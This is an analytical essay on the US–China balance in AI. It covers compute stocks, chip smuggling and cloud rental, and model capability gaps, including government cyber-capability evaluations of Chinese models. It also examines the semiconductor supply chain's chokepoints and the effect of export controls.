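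Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to reread a large part of the model, so bandwidth often limits how fast the model can run. China's chips compare better on bandwidth than on arithmetic. For instance, Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, does less than a sixth as much arithmetic as an H100 but has slightly more bandwidth. A ratio of 6 to 1 may therefore be a better guide to how many AI workers each side could run, while 10 to 1 is closer to the gap in training. Both ratios are approximate, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that newer hardware can improve performance when running models by much more than its raw arithmetic suggests.

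The Epoch AI figure in the table comes from the same newsletter, which puts 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in the US and about 10% in China. That figure covers several years of deliveries, whereas Pilz and Khan estimate the stock at one date, so both could be right if China's share of new chips has fallen. The other 18% went to third countries. If Chinese companies rented a third of that and American companies the rest, the US would lead China by about 5 to 1 in compute used.

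These totals also go out of date quickly. Bogaart and colleagues find that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so an estimate from the start of a year can miss much of what is running by the end of it.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody publishes a register of who uses which chips. Analysts can count sales and large data centres reasonably well, but they have to guess at smuggling and renting, and most of that uncertainty concerns China.

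Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million from legal purchases and domestic production, and a total of 1.9 million using the median smuggling estimate. Across the 90% interval for smuggling alone, the total ranges from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, nearly a twofold difference.

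Rented compute is even harder to measure. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. The upper figure is the most they could rent after allowing for American labs' use, and the real amount is probably far lower. But even the lower figure would add about a third to the stock inside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also stresses how widely the estimates vary, and proposes that the US government reduce the uncertainty by making cloud companies identify their customers.

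The estimated tenfold gap could easily be sixfold in reality, but these figures are hard to reconcile with parity between the leading developers. To match the American average, a Chinese developer would need access to ten times the compute that Pilz and Khan attribute to it.

### The companies behind the American total

A few companies own most of the American chips. According to Epoch AI data cited in the post on cloud renting, the main US cloud providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. The Brookings Institution reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend just over $53 billion over three years. The American companies therefore average about $160 billion each per year, compared with $18 billion for Alibaba. That ratio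 of about nine to one is close to the gap in compute.

AI developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud providers, some of which, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models. In a software explosion, AI research might become by far the most valuable use of compute. A provider could then raise its prices, decline to renew a contract, or keep its chips for its own models. Google has both chips and frontier models, so it would be less exposed to this risk than a developer that rents.

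A national lead in compute could therefore become a lead for one company, and it isn't obvious which. The company with the best algorithms might lack the chips to exploit them fully, while the companies with the most chips might have weaker models. If they made a deal, together they could have much more compute than any single developer has now. The US government would have no direct control over those chips unless it gained that control by law or contract.

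### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the US. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had instead predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, but it also argued that a snapshot of model quality would matter less than America's advantage in total compute.

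By another widely cited measure, the gap between the top US and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Caixin Global (2026) puts it at 2.7%. But a small difference in score can still take months to close. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now Chinese. On Epoch's index, the best open-weight models have been an average of 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That is less than 5% of the top score of 174, yet Epoch AI equates it to a lag of four months.

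Even the conversion into months is uncertain. Epoch notes that 8 points is also about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart. The conversion is difficult partly because companies release models in jumps, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the American frontier reaches a score of 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if measured from the January model, but three months behind if measured from the July model. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through the American scores, which gives a gap of six months.

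Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, shows how much the measured gap between models can depend on the test. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". A week after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which found a much wider gap.

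*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The two institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models.

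The assessment was preliminary and narrow. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores came from a wider range of tasks. The simulated network had no active defenders. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions, which have those safeguards on, would refuse more of this work.

Tests of other models show a lag of a few months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Most recently, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs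 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Moonshot model released in October matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

Commentators in late 2026 estimated slightly longer lags. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, estimates that the US leads by six to nine months and has about seven times as much compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates a lag of up to nine months and points to export controls, still-maturing Chinese chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation.

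None of these tests measures how well a model does AI research, which is the ability that matters most for a software explosion. Cyberattacks are a closer match than general knowledge questions because they involve long stretches of independent technical work, but UK AISI warns against using its results to judge other abilities. A model can also be close to the frontier on general measures but well behind it on hard technical work, as Kimi K3 is.

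### Why ten times the chips gives a lead of months

Rapid growth in effective compute makes a seven-month lag less surprising, despite a tenfold compute gap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, a Chinese developer with the same algorithms and a tenth of the training compute would be about 12 months behind. The observed average is shorter, but 12 months is within Epoch's range of four to 14.

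It is harder to explain why Chinese algorithms are anywhere near as good. Under the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a developer with ten times the research effort would eventually lead by about two years in algorithms alone if neither side learned from the other. The compute gap may not have lasted long enough for that, and research effort probably rises more slowly than compute. Even so, a lag of seven months suggests that methods are spreading quickly between the US and China.

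Training a strong model also takes only a small part of a large developer's compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10^26 operations. A B300 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so a developer with 130,000 B300-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days at 40% of peak speed. With a third of those chips, it would need about a month. The average top-five Chinese developer therefore has enough chips to train a model of that size, but not enough to do the research needed to discover how. It can avoid most of that research by learning from others.

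**Distillation** is one way to do this. A developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves compute because the stronger model's owner has already done the trial and error that led to good answers. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports that US officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections.

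Distillation would also help explain Kimi K3's uneven results, as The Decoder suggests. A student model learns best what appears in its teacher's outputs. American developers restrict what their public models will do in cyberattacks, so those skills would be harder to copy than general knowledge or ordinary coding. This evidence is only circumstantial, because a model trained less on cyberattacks would show the same pattern. The crackdown that Ahmed describes might provide a better test. If it succeeds and Chinese models fall further behind while their compute keeps growing on trend, distillation was probably important. But tighter chip controls are arriving at the same time, so it will be hard to separate their effects from those of the crackdown.

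Companies can also learn from open publication, which is cheaper and legal. A paper that describes a better training method saves its readers the failed experiments behind it. Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, which lets other Chinese companies study and build on them without a government project to pool research. American companies can read the same papers and download the same models, so Chinese openness mostly stops Chinese companies from repeating each other's work and does little by itself to close the gap with the US. American publications help China more, because American companies have more results that others lack.

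Methods also spread when researchers move between countries. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers move to the US for higher salaries and more compute. American labs gain talent trained in China, but researchers who later return take home knowledge of what worked and what didn't.

Theft could close the gap faster than any of these. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A thief with suitable chips could have the leader's model running within days. There is little public evidence that stolen weights explain the present lag, since a company that released a stolen frontier model would be level with the frontier, and Chinese models have always been at least four months behind on Epoch's index. However, a state might use a stolen model in secret, and the theft of methods would be much harder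 to detect because the results would look like those of good research.

More efficient Chinese designs also help explain the smaller gap. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency and other goals besides building the most capable model to both industry constraints and government policy. UK AISI reports that on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These are advertised prices, which include profit margins and may be a poor measure of the compute each model uses. DeepSeek's model was also worse at long, difficult work, getting less far than Opus 4.5 in the simulated network attack.

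If even a small part of the price difference reflects compute, China's shortage of AI workers for routine tasks is less severe than a count of chips implies. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. Chinese developers don't control those chips, so this helps their market share more than their research.

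Finally, American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Suppose an American developer with ten times the compute of a Chinese one spends 70% of it on customers, and the Chinese developer spends 40%. Their research compute then differs only fivefold. The real shares may be quite different, but in an intelligence explosion the American company could stop serving some customers and use those chips for research. In this example, moving all the customer chips would more than triple its research compute, while the Chinese company could not even double its own. A lead of months under normal business conditions might therefore understate the advantage that having more chips could give in an emergency.

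### When copying stops helping

Methods can spread in weeks or months, while a stock of chips takes years to build. Fast copying helps a follower keep up as long as the leader's methods are visible and the follower has enough chips to use them. Even then, copying closes only part of the gap, because a follower with the same model and fewer chips still runs fewer AI researchers.

Distillation would stop if the leader kept its best models internal. The follower would have no answers to collect and might not know what was possible. But in a country with several frontier developers, rivals could still learn from whichever one kept selling access. A company that withheld its models would also give up revenue that pays for chips, and Wang lists higher revenue among the American labs' advantages. Withholding would make financial sense only if the internal model produced something worth more than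 the lost sales. A model that can do most of a lab's research might well be worth that much.

Secrecy would also make the lead harder to measure. Epoch AI and UK AISI mostly compare models that companies have released. If an American developer stopped releasing its best work, Chinese models would appear to catch up while the real gap grew. UK AISI's December comparison may already understate the gap, because Claude Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model.

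Faster progress would hurt the follower even if the leader kept releasing everything. Copying takes time, since the follower has to wait for a release, gather data and train a model. The faster effective compute grows, the further behind the same delay leaves the follower. Methods that work only at a scale the follower can't reach would also be no help to it.

Keeping models internal does nothing to prevent the theft of weights, and it makes them a more valuable target. Anthropic argues that America mainly needs to avoid squandering its advantage, which includes not making it easier for China to catch up. The company has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, but the risk it describes is real. If a leader spent six months on a secret software explosion and its weights were then stolen, the thief would gain the results of all six months at once. The leader's remaining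 advantages would be its larger stock of chips and whatever it had already done with its better models.

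## The semiconductor supply chain and its chokepoints

A lead in chips lasts only while the leader can keep adding to its stock, and no country makes AI chips alone. American companies design most of them, but they depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, chemicals from Japan and machines from the Netherlands. Several of these steps are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that one of them could halt every later step. These suppliers could therefore affect who leads an intelligence explosion without having frontier models of their own.

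### From design to data centre

Chip designers use specialised software to turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors. Synopsys and Cadence in the US and Siemens in Germany sell most of this software. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts their combined share at 74%. Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI processors, but some of its biggest customers also design their own. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google works with Broadcom on its chips, while Amazon gets help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Design needs no factory, so it can expand as fast as companies can find engineers, or AI that does their work.

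The physical chip begins as a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. Five firms make 90% of wafers, and the two largest, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese. Japanese companies also lead in photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.

The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described how EUV machines make it. A laser hits a tiny droplet of tin three times, and the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A mask, which works like a stencil, patterns the light before it exposes the photoresist on the wafer. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells these machines, which cost $300–400 million each.

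A fab repeats this patterning many times, adding and removing material in between. Most new AI chips use the 3-nanometre (3 nm) generation, in which a wafer goes through about 70 rounds of patterning, 20 of them with EUV light. TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92%, but that figure comes from research published in 2021. The share is probably somewhat lower now, because TSMC has since opened a fab in Arizona. A new fab takes two to three years to build.

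Memory makers stack layers of memory to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the US make all the HBM produced outside China. TSMC then places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin piece of silicon full of tiny wires. This step, called advanced packaging, gives the processor much faster access to its memory than an ordinary circuit board could.

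Finally, Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the chips into servers. Many of the circuit boards come from China, and Patel names the Chinese company Victory Giant as one of Nvidia's largest suppliers. Data centres are quick to build by comparison, and Amazon has finished some in eight months.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market whose three firms hold 57%, 22% and 21% scores

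57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for high-bandwidth memory at about 4,200. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is 2.4. The largest firm has about 57% of the market, and the other two firms' shares are inferred from the index.

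The table gives Akimitsu's July 2026 figures. Where the study has only the leading share, squaring that share gives a minimum for the index.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | Index | What limits expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% | 2,030 | Skilled engineers |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | at least 7,400 | Skilled engineers |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 | Several months to build each machine; long order backlog |
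| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | at least 8,460, by country | Two to three years for a new fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% | 4,174 | Factory space |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | Capacity grew by well over half in 2026 |

Cloud computing (1,410) and the use of frontier models (about 1,150) are far less concentrated. AI therefore looks like a competitive industry to its customers, although nearly all of its suppliers depend on the same few factories.

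Counting by firm can also hide a country's power. SK Hynix and Samsung compete with each other, but both would need export licences if South Korea decided to require them. Counted by country, the index for high-bandwidth memory rises to about 6,700 using the shares above. It rises to 7,450 using the shares in Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which gives the two Korean firms a combined 85% of the market and Micron 15%.

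However, the index predicts shortages poorly. Advanced packaging scores almost twice as high as memory, yet packaging is getting easier to buy and memory is not. Shortages depend at least as much on how fast suppliers can expand as on how many there are.

### What is scarce in 2026

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC has since expanded quickly. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that capacity would rise from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 120,000–130,000 by the end of 2026. In *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), techsoda expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year. Other firms can do some of this work too. Nvidia has used Amkor, an American company, and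 Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's own packaging method.

Memory became the bottleneck in 2025. The four largest American designers of AI chips used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of that year, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

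High-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, is scarce partly because it takes so much manufacturing capacity to make. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that it needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the next generation will need nearly four times as much. Each AI chip also carries more of it than before. And ordinary memory has become so expensive that manufacturers can now earn as much from it, so they no longer have their usual reason to switch production to high-bandwidth memory.

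Outbidding phone makers used to be an easier way for AI companies to get more processors. AI chips took only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. But Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output is just under 60% in 2026 and will reach 86% in 2027. That leaves little to take from other customers, so further growth needs more capacity, and TSMC has run short of cleanroom space for new machines. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to remain short of capacity for two years.

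Patel thinks the shortage will reach EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. The calculation starts with the chips needed to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin, Nvidia's newest processor. Making them takes about 55,000 3 nm wafers, each with 20 rounds of EUV patterning, or 1.1 million rounds. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 590,000 rounds a year, so a gigawatt of new chips each year requires about 3.5 machines.

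The number of machines needed depends heavily on how fast they run. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure. At that speed, 1.1 machines would be enough. Fabs run them more slowly than the rating because difficult layers need longer exposures, but any increase in speed would produce more chips without new machines.

ASML is also expanding faster than Patel expected. Patel thought it would make about 80 machines in 2027 and little more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. In July, ASML (2026) announced plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, from about 65 machines in 2026, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. The second increase would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year, two years ahead of Patel's forecast. But chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in October that the planned increases would not meet demand (ASML, *Q3 FY2026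 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) estimates that TSMC will get 38 machines in 2027 but wants about 45.

Producing machines faster raises the total only slowly, because so many are already in use. Patel's estimate starts at 250–300 machines and reaches about 700 by the end of 2030. Under ASML's newer plans, the total would be about 755 if output stayed flat after 2028, and about 860 if it kept growing by 30% a year.

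Shortages like these tend to protect whoever is already ahead. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute, measured by power consumption, will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year, a country that buys most of the new chips could have more than half of the world's stock within a year or two. At 1.25-fold, the new chips would make up only a fifth of the stock after a year, so even a country that bought all of them would still be far behind.

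### What AI could speed up

An AI-technology explosion would start with improvements that need only a new chip design, which fabs can start printing within weeks. Each wafer then spends roughly three months or more in production, so even perfect designs would take months to reach data centres.

After that, the effect could be very large. Suppose AI designs a chip that has ten times the performance of today's and needs the same wafers and memory. If fabs make as many chips in a year as already exist, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, five weeks of output would match the performance of all existing chips. The country that owned the design would gain far more from those five weeks than from years of building fabs for the old chip.

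Memory would limit the gain, however. Memory bandwidth often caps how fast a chip can generate text, so a processor that does ten times as much arithmetic may run a model hardly any faster. Training and other work that reuses data heavily would benefit more. AI designers would have good reason to look for chips and models that need less memory.

In an emergency, memory makers could also move production away from consumer goods. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for the high-bandwidth memory used for AI. But high-bandwidth memory takes three times as many wafers per bit, so the freed wafers would yield only about 27% more of it. That would help, but it is small compared with a doubling of demand.

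AI could also get more output from existing factories. ASML sells upgrades for machines it has already installed, and its next model should process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, a gain of 13%. TSMC has moved some production steps to other fabs to free up its 3 nm lines. Adjustments like these suit AI because they involve a lot of measurement and optimisation and need only modest physical changes.

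New kinds of machines take much longer. ASML started developing High-NA EUV, its next generation, more than ten years ago. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is now using it for some layers of a processor made in Oregon. Samsung plans to follow in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. AI might have shortened the research, but customers would still have had to test the machine and fit it into their production, and suppliers would still have had to learn to make unusually precise lenses and light sources.

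Building more of the existing machines also takes time. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is trying to cut the time between starting assembly and shipping from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. ASML also needs parts from companies that have never expanded on this scale. Once progress depends on more machines and more fabs, much of the remaining work is physical, and speeding it up would require a full-stack explosion with robots.

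If an AI-technology explosion began in 2027, memory would probably be the first bottleneck, followed closely by space for 3 nm production. EUV machines would become the main bottleneck later in the decade. South Korea and Taiwan would therefore have more influence at the start than the Netherlands, even though the Netherlands is the only one of the three with a complete monopoly, held by ASML on EUV machines.

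### How much leverage the suppliers have

TSMC already affects which American company gets ahead. According to Patel, Nvidia secured most of the 3 nm capacity because it ordered early and signed contracts it couldn't cancel. When Google asked for more, TSMC could offer only 5–10% extra for 2026. In an intelligence explosion, a few months' priority at TSMC might help a company more than a better chip design. But TSMC has allocated this capacity for commercial reasons, and using the same power against the United States would be very different.

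How quickly an embargo would slow AI chip production depends on what is withheld. Without Korean memory or Taiwanese processors, production of new AI chips would stop once stocks ran out. If ASML stopped selling machines, the existing ones would keep running. If about 340 are in use at the end of 2026 and ASML would have delivered 85 in 2027, an embargo would leave about 340 at the end of that year instead of 425, a fifth fewer. Refusing to service existing machines would do more damage, though how soon they would fail is hard to estimate.

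Japan's chemicals fall in between, because fabs use them up and have to keep buying more. During a political dispute in 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. South Korean chipmakers kept producing and looked for other suppliers. The episode shows how a buyer can respond to pressure, but not how long one could manage without Japanese supplies, because Japan required export licenses rather than banning exports.

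The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would also expose themselves to retaliation if they cut off the US. The light source in ASML's machines comes from San Diego and another major component comes from Connecticut, so the US could stop ASML from making new machines. TSMC and Samsung rely on American design software and sell to American customers. Japan and South Korea host US troops and Taiwan depends on American weapons, so a government that cut off the US during a confrontation with China might lose its main protector.

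The countries that control the chokepoints have few AI developers that could use the chips instead. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%, despite ASML's monopoly. ASML has bought a stake in the French developer Mistral, but this does not give Mistral as much compute as its American rivals. A supplier that withheld its products would slow down the leader without taking its place, and China might benefit most.

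Charging more is easier. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion and the 3.5 EUV machines needed to make its chips at $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of that. Even if ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would cost at most 2.4% more, and less in practice because the machines last for many years. Patel said in March that ASML had never raised prices by more than its machines improved. By October, ASML had finished negotiating higher prices with its main customers, which are due to take full effect from 2028.

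So the allies could realistically bargain for money, a share of the chips, access to the best models, or a say in how the US uses them. Their chances would be best if they acted together, since the US could replace some Korean memory with Micron's but could not replace every supplier at once. Their position would weaken if a software explosion came first. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a fast takeoff would leave no time for new fabs to matter. For the same reason, threats to stop future deliveries would have little effect on a company that already had enough chips.

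### If Taiwan stopped producing

A war or blockade would be far more damaging than a trade dispute because it could stop processor production, packaging and much server assembly at once. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of annual output, and a blockade about 5%. Both estimates predate most of the recent growth in AI spending.

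The effect on the AI race would depend on how long production stopped. The United States would keep the chips it already had, so a software explosion could continue there. But if its compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, a one-year halt would leave it with 40% of the compute it had expected. China makes some of its own AI chips. If its stock doubled over the same year while the American stock stayed the same, a tenfold American lead would shrink to fivefold.

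This would badly hurt China. Its companies also buy processors from foreign fabs for phones and other products, and a war would put its trade at risk. But a Chinese government that expected to fall permanently behind might accept losses that would make no sense in ordinary times.

New fabs outside Taiwan reduce the danger only gradually. TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona fab in late 2024, using a process one generation older than 3 nm. Lapedus reports that TSMC is adding 3 nm capacity in Arizona and may do so in Japan, but is also expanding one fab in Taiwan and converting part of another. Intel makes advanced processors in Oregon. Samsung has won orders from Tesla and, according to Chiam and colleagues, entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain.

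These alternatives would cover only a small part of the loss. If Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge chips, production elsewhere would have to rise more than twelvefold to replace it. Chips designed for TSMC also need substantial design changes before Intel or Samsung can make them. Processors made in Arizona are of little use until they are packaged with memory, which TSMC still does mostly in Taiwan. American fabs could keep AI development going during a crisis, but for several years it would grow more slowly than it does now.

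### China's hold on materials

China controls a chokepoint at the start of the chain, in raw materials. Of the world's supply, it produces about 99% of gallium and about 79% of germanium, processes 90% of rare earths and mines 79% of tungsten. Germanium goes into the optical fibre that connects servers. AI processors are made mainly of silicon, so some of these materials matter more for related equipment than for the processors themselves. For example, the machines that make chips contain rare-earth magnets.

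These materials cost so little compared with the finished chip that even a steep rise in their price would barely affect its cost. A shortage could still stop production, and Akimitsu concludes that the real danger is losing the supply altogether.

China has already tested this power. It introduced export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned sales of both to the US in 2024. In October 2025, it announced rules under which companies anywhere in the world would need a licence to trade many products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. It then delayed those rules for a year as part of a trade truce. Rhodium Group doubts China could enforce them everywhere, but thinks targeting a few companies might be enough to win concessions.

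China's hold comes mostly from refining capacity rather than geology, so other countries could break it. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3% of the reserves, although it does have about half of the world's rare-earth reserves. Gallium is a by-product of making alumina for aluminium, and plants outside China could recover it by adding equipment. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc operations could supply five times current production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, so new producers would probably need guaranteed buyers or subsidies.

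Rare earths would take longer because mining projects outside China need about eight years on average, according to Rhodium Group, which expects China to keep substantial leverage through the end of the decade. Stockpiles could cover part of that time. The world produced only about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, for example, so a reserve large enough for essential chip equipment would take up little space.

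China's threat would be most effective against an AI-technology explosion that had begun to need many new machines. It would do little to stop a company from running the chips it already had. Carrying it out would also give the US and its allies a reason to stop servicing the foreign equipment in China's own fabs.

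## China's chip supply and the effect of export controls

Chinese AI companies get their compute from chips made in China, legally imported foreign chips, smuggled foreign chips, and chips rented in data centres abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of the total. The US could cut off most of the rented chips within months, but it can do little about smuggled chips already in China except make them hard to replace.

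### The four channels

The table puts all four channels into B300-equivalents, counting one B300 as 2.5 H100s.

| Channel | B300-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China (Huawei) | 62,000–160,000 | Made in 2026 |
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H20 | about 90,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 | about 16,000 | December 2025 to November 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | about 260,000 (range 120,000–640,000) | Through 2025 |
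| Remote access | about 670,000 | In use at the end of 2026 |

The rows cover different periods and leave out some older chips, so they don't add up to China's total stock.

China's legal imports of AI chips have shrunk to very little. In 2024, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to stay within US limits. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US began requiring licences for them in April 2025. The US has allowed sales of the much stronger H200 since December 2025, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China. An H200 has the same processor as an H100 but more memory, so 40,000 of them provide roughly 1%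 of the compute of an average top-five American developer.

Smuggling has brought in far more. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 combines two calculations. One starts from chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, and gives about 530,000. The other starts from sales on the grey market inside China, and gives about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. Investigators and journalists have found only part of the smuggling, and nobody knows what share. Epoch AI's middle assumption is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It then lowers the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. By its median estimates, smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

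Trade statistics may provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz tentatively attributes the gap to smuggling. Several alleged cases imply a price of $25,000–35,000 a chip, at which the gap would amount to roughly 90,000–130,000 chips from Malaysia alone.

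In *No Red Flags*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). If servers and cooling double the power that each chip uses, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or enough B300s to match the computing power of 1.6 million H100s. That is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure also includes chips that arrived in 2026. The firm sells supply-chain data and keeps many of its sources private.

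Even a single case of suspected smuggling can be hard to resolve. Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 of its chips, and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If the 50,000 did go to China, they outnumber all the H200s that have entered the country under licence.

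Remote access is now probably China's largest foreign source of compute. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative founded by Konstantin Pilz, estimates that about 13% of this access comes from data centres in the US (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). ByteDance accounts for most of that share, and the centre expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026. These figures fit a total of about 670,000 B300-equivalents, since 13% of that is 87,000 and ByteDance's 60,000 would be just over two-thirds of it. However, the centre's range for ByteDance is 10,000 to 200,000, so the total could also be far from 670,000.

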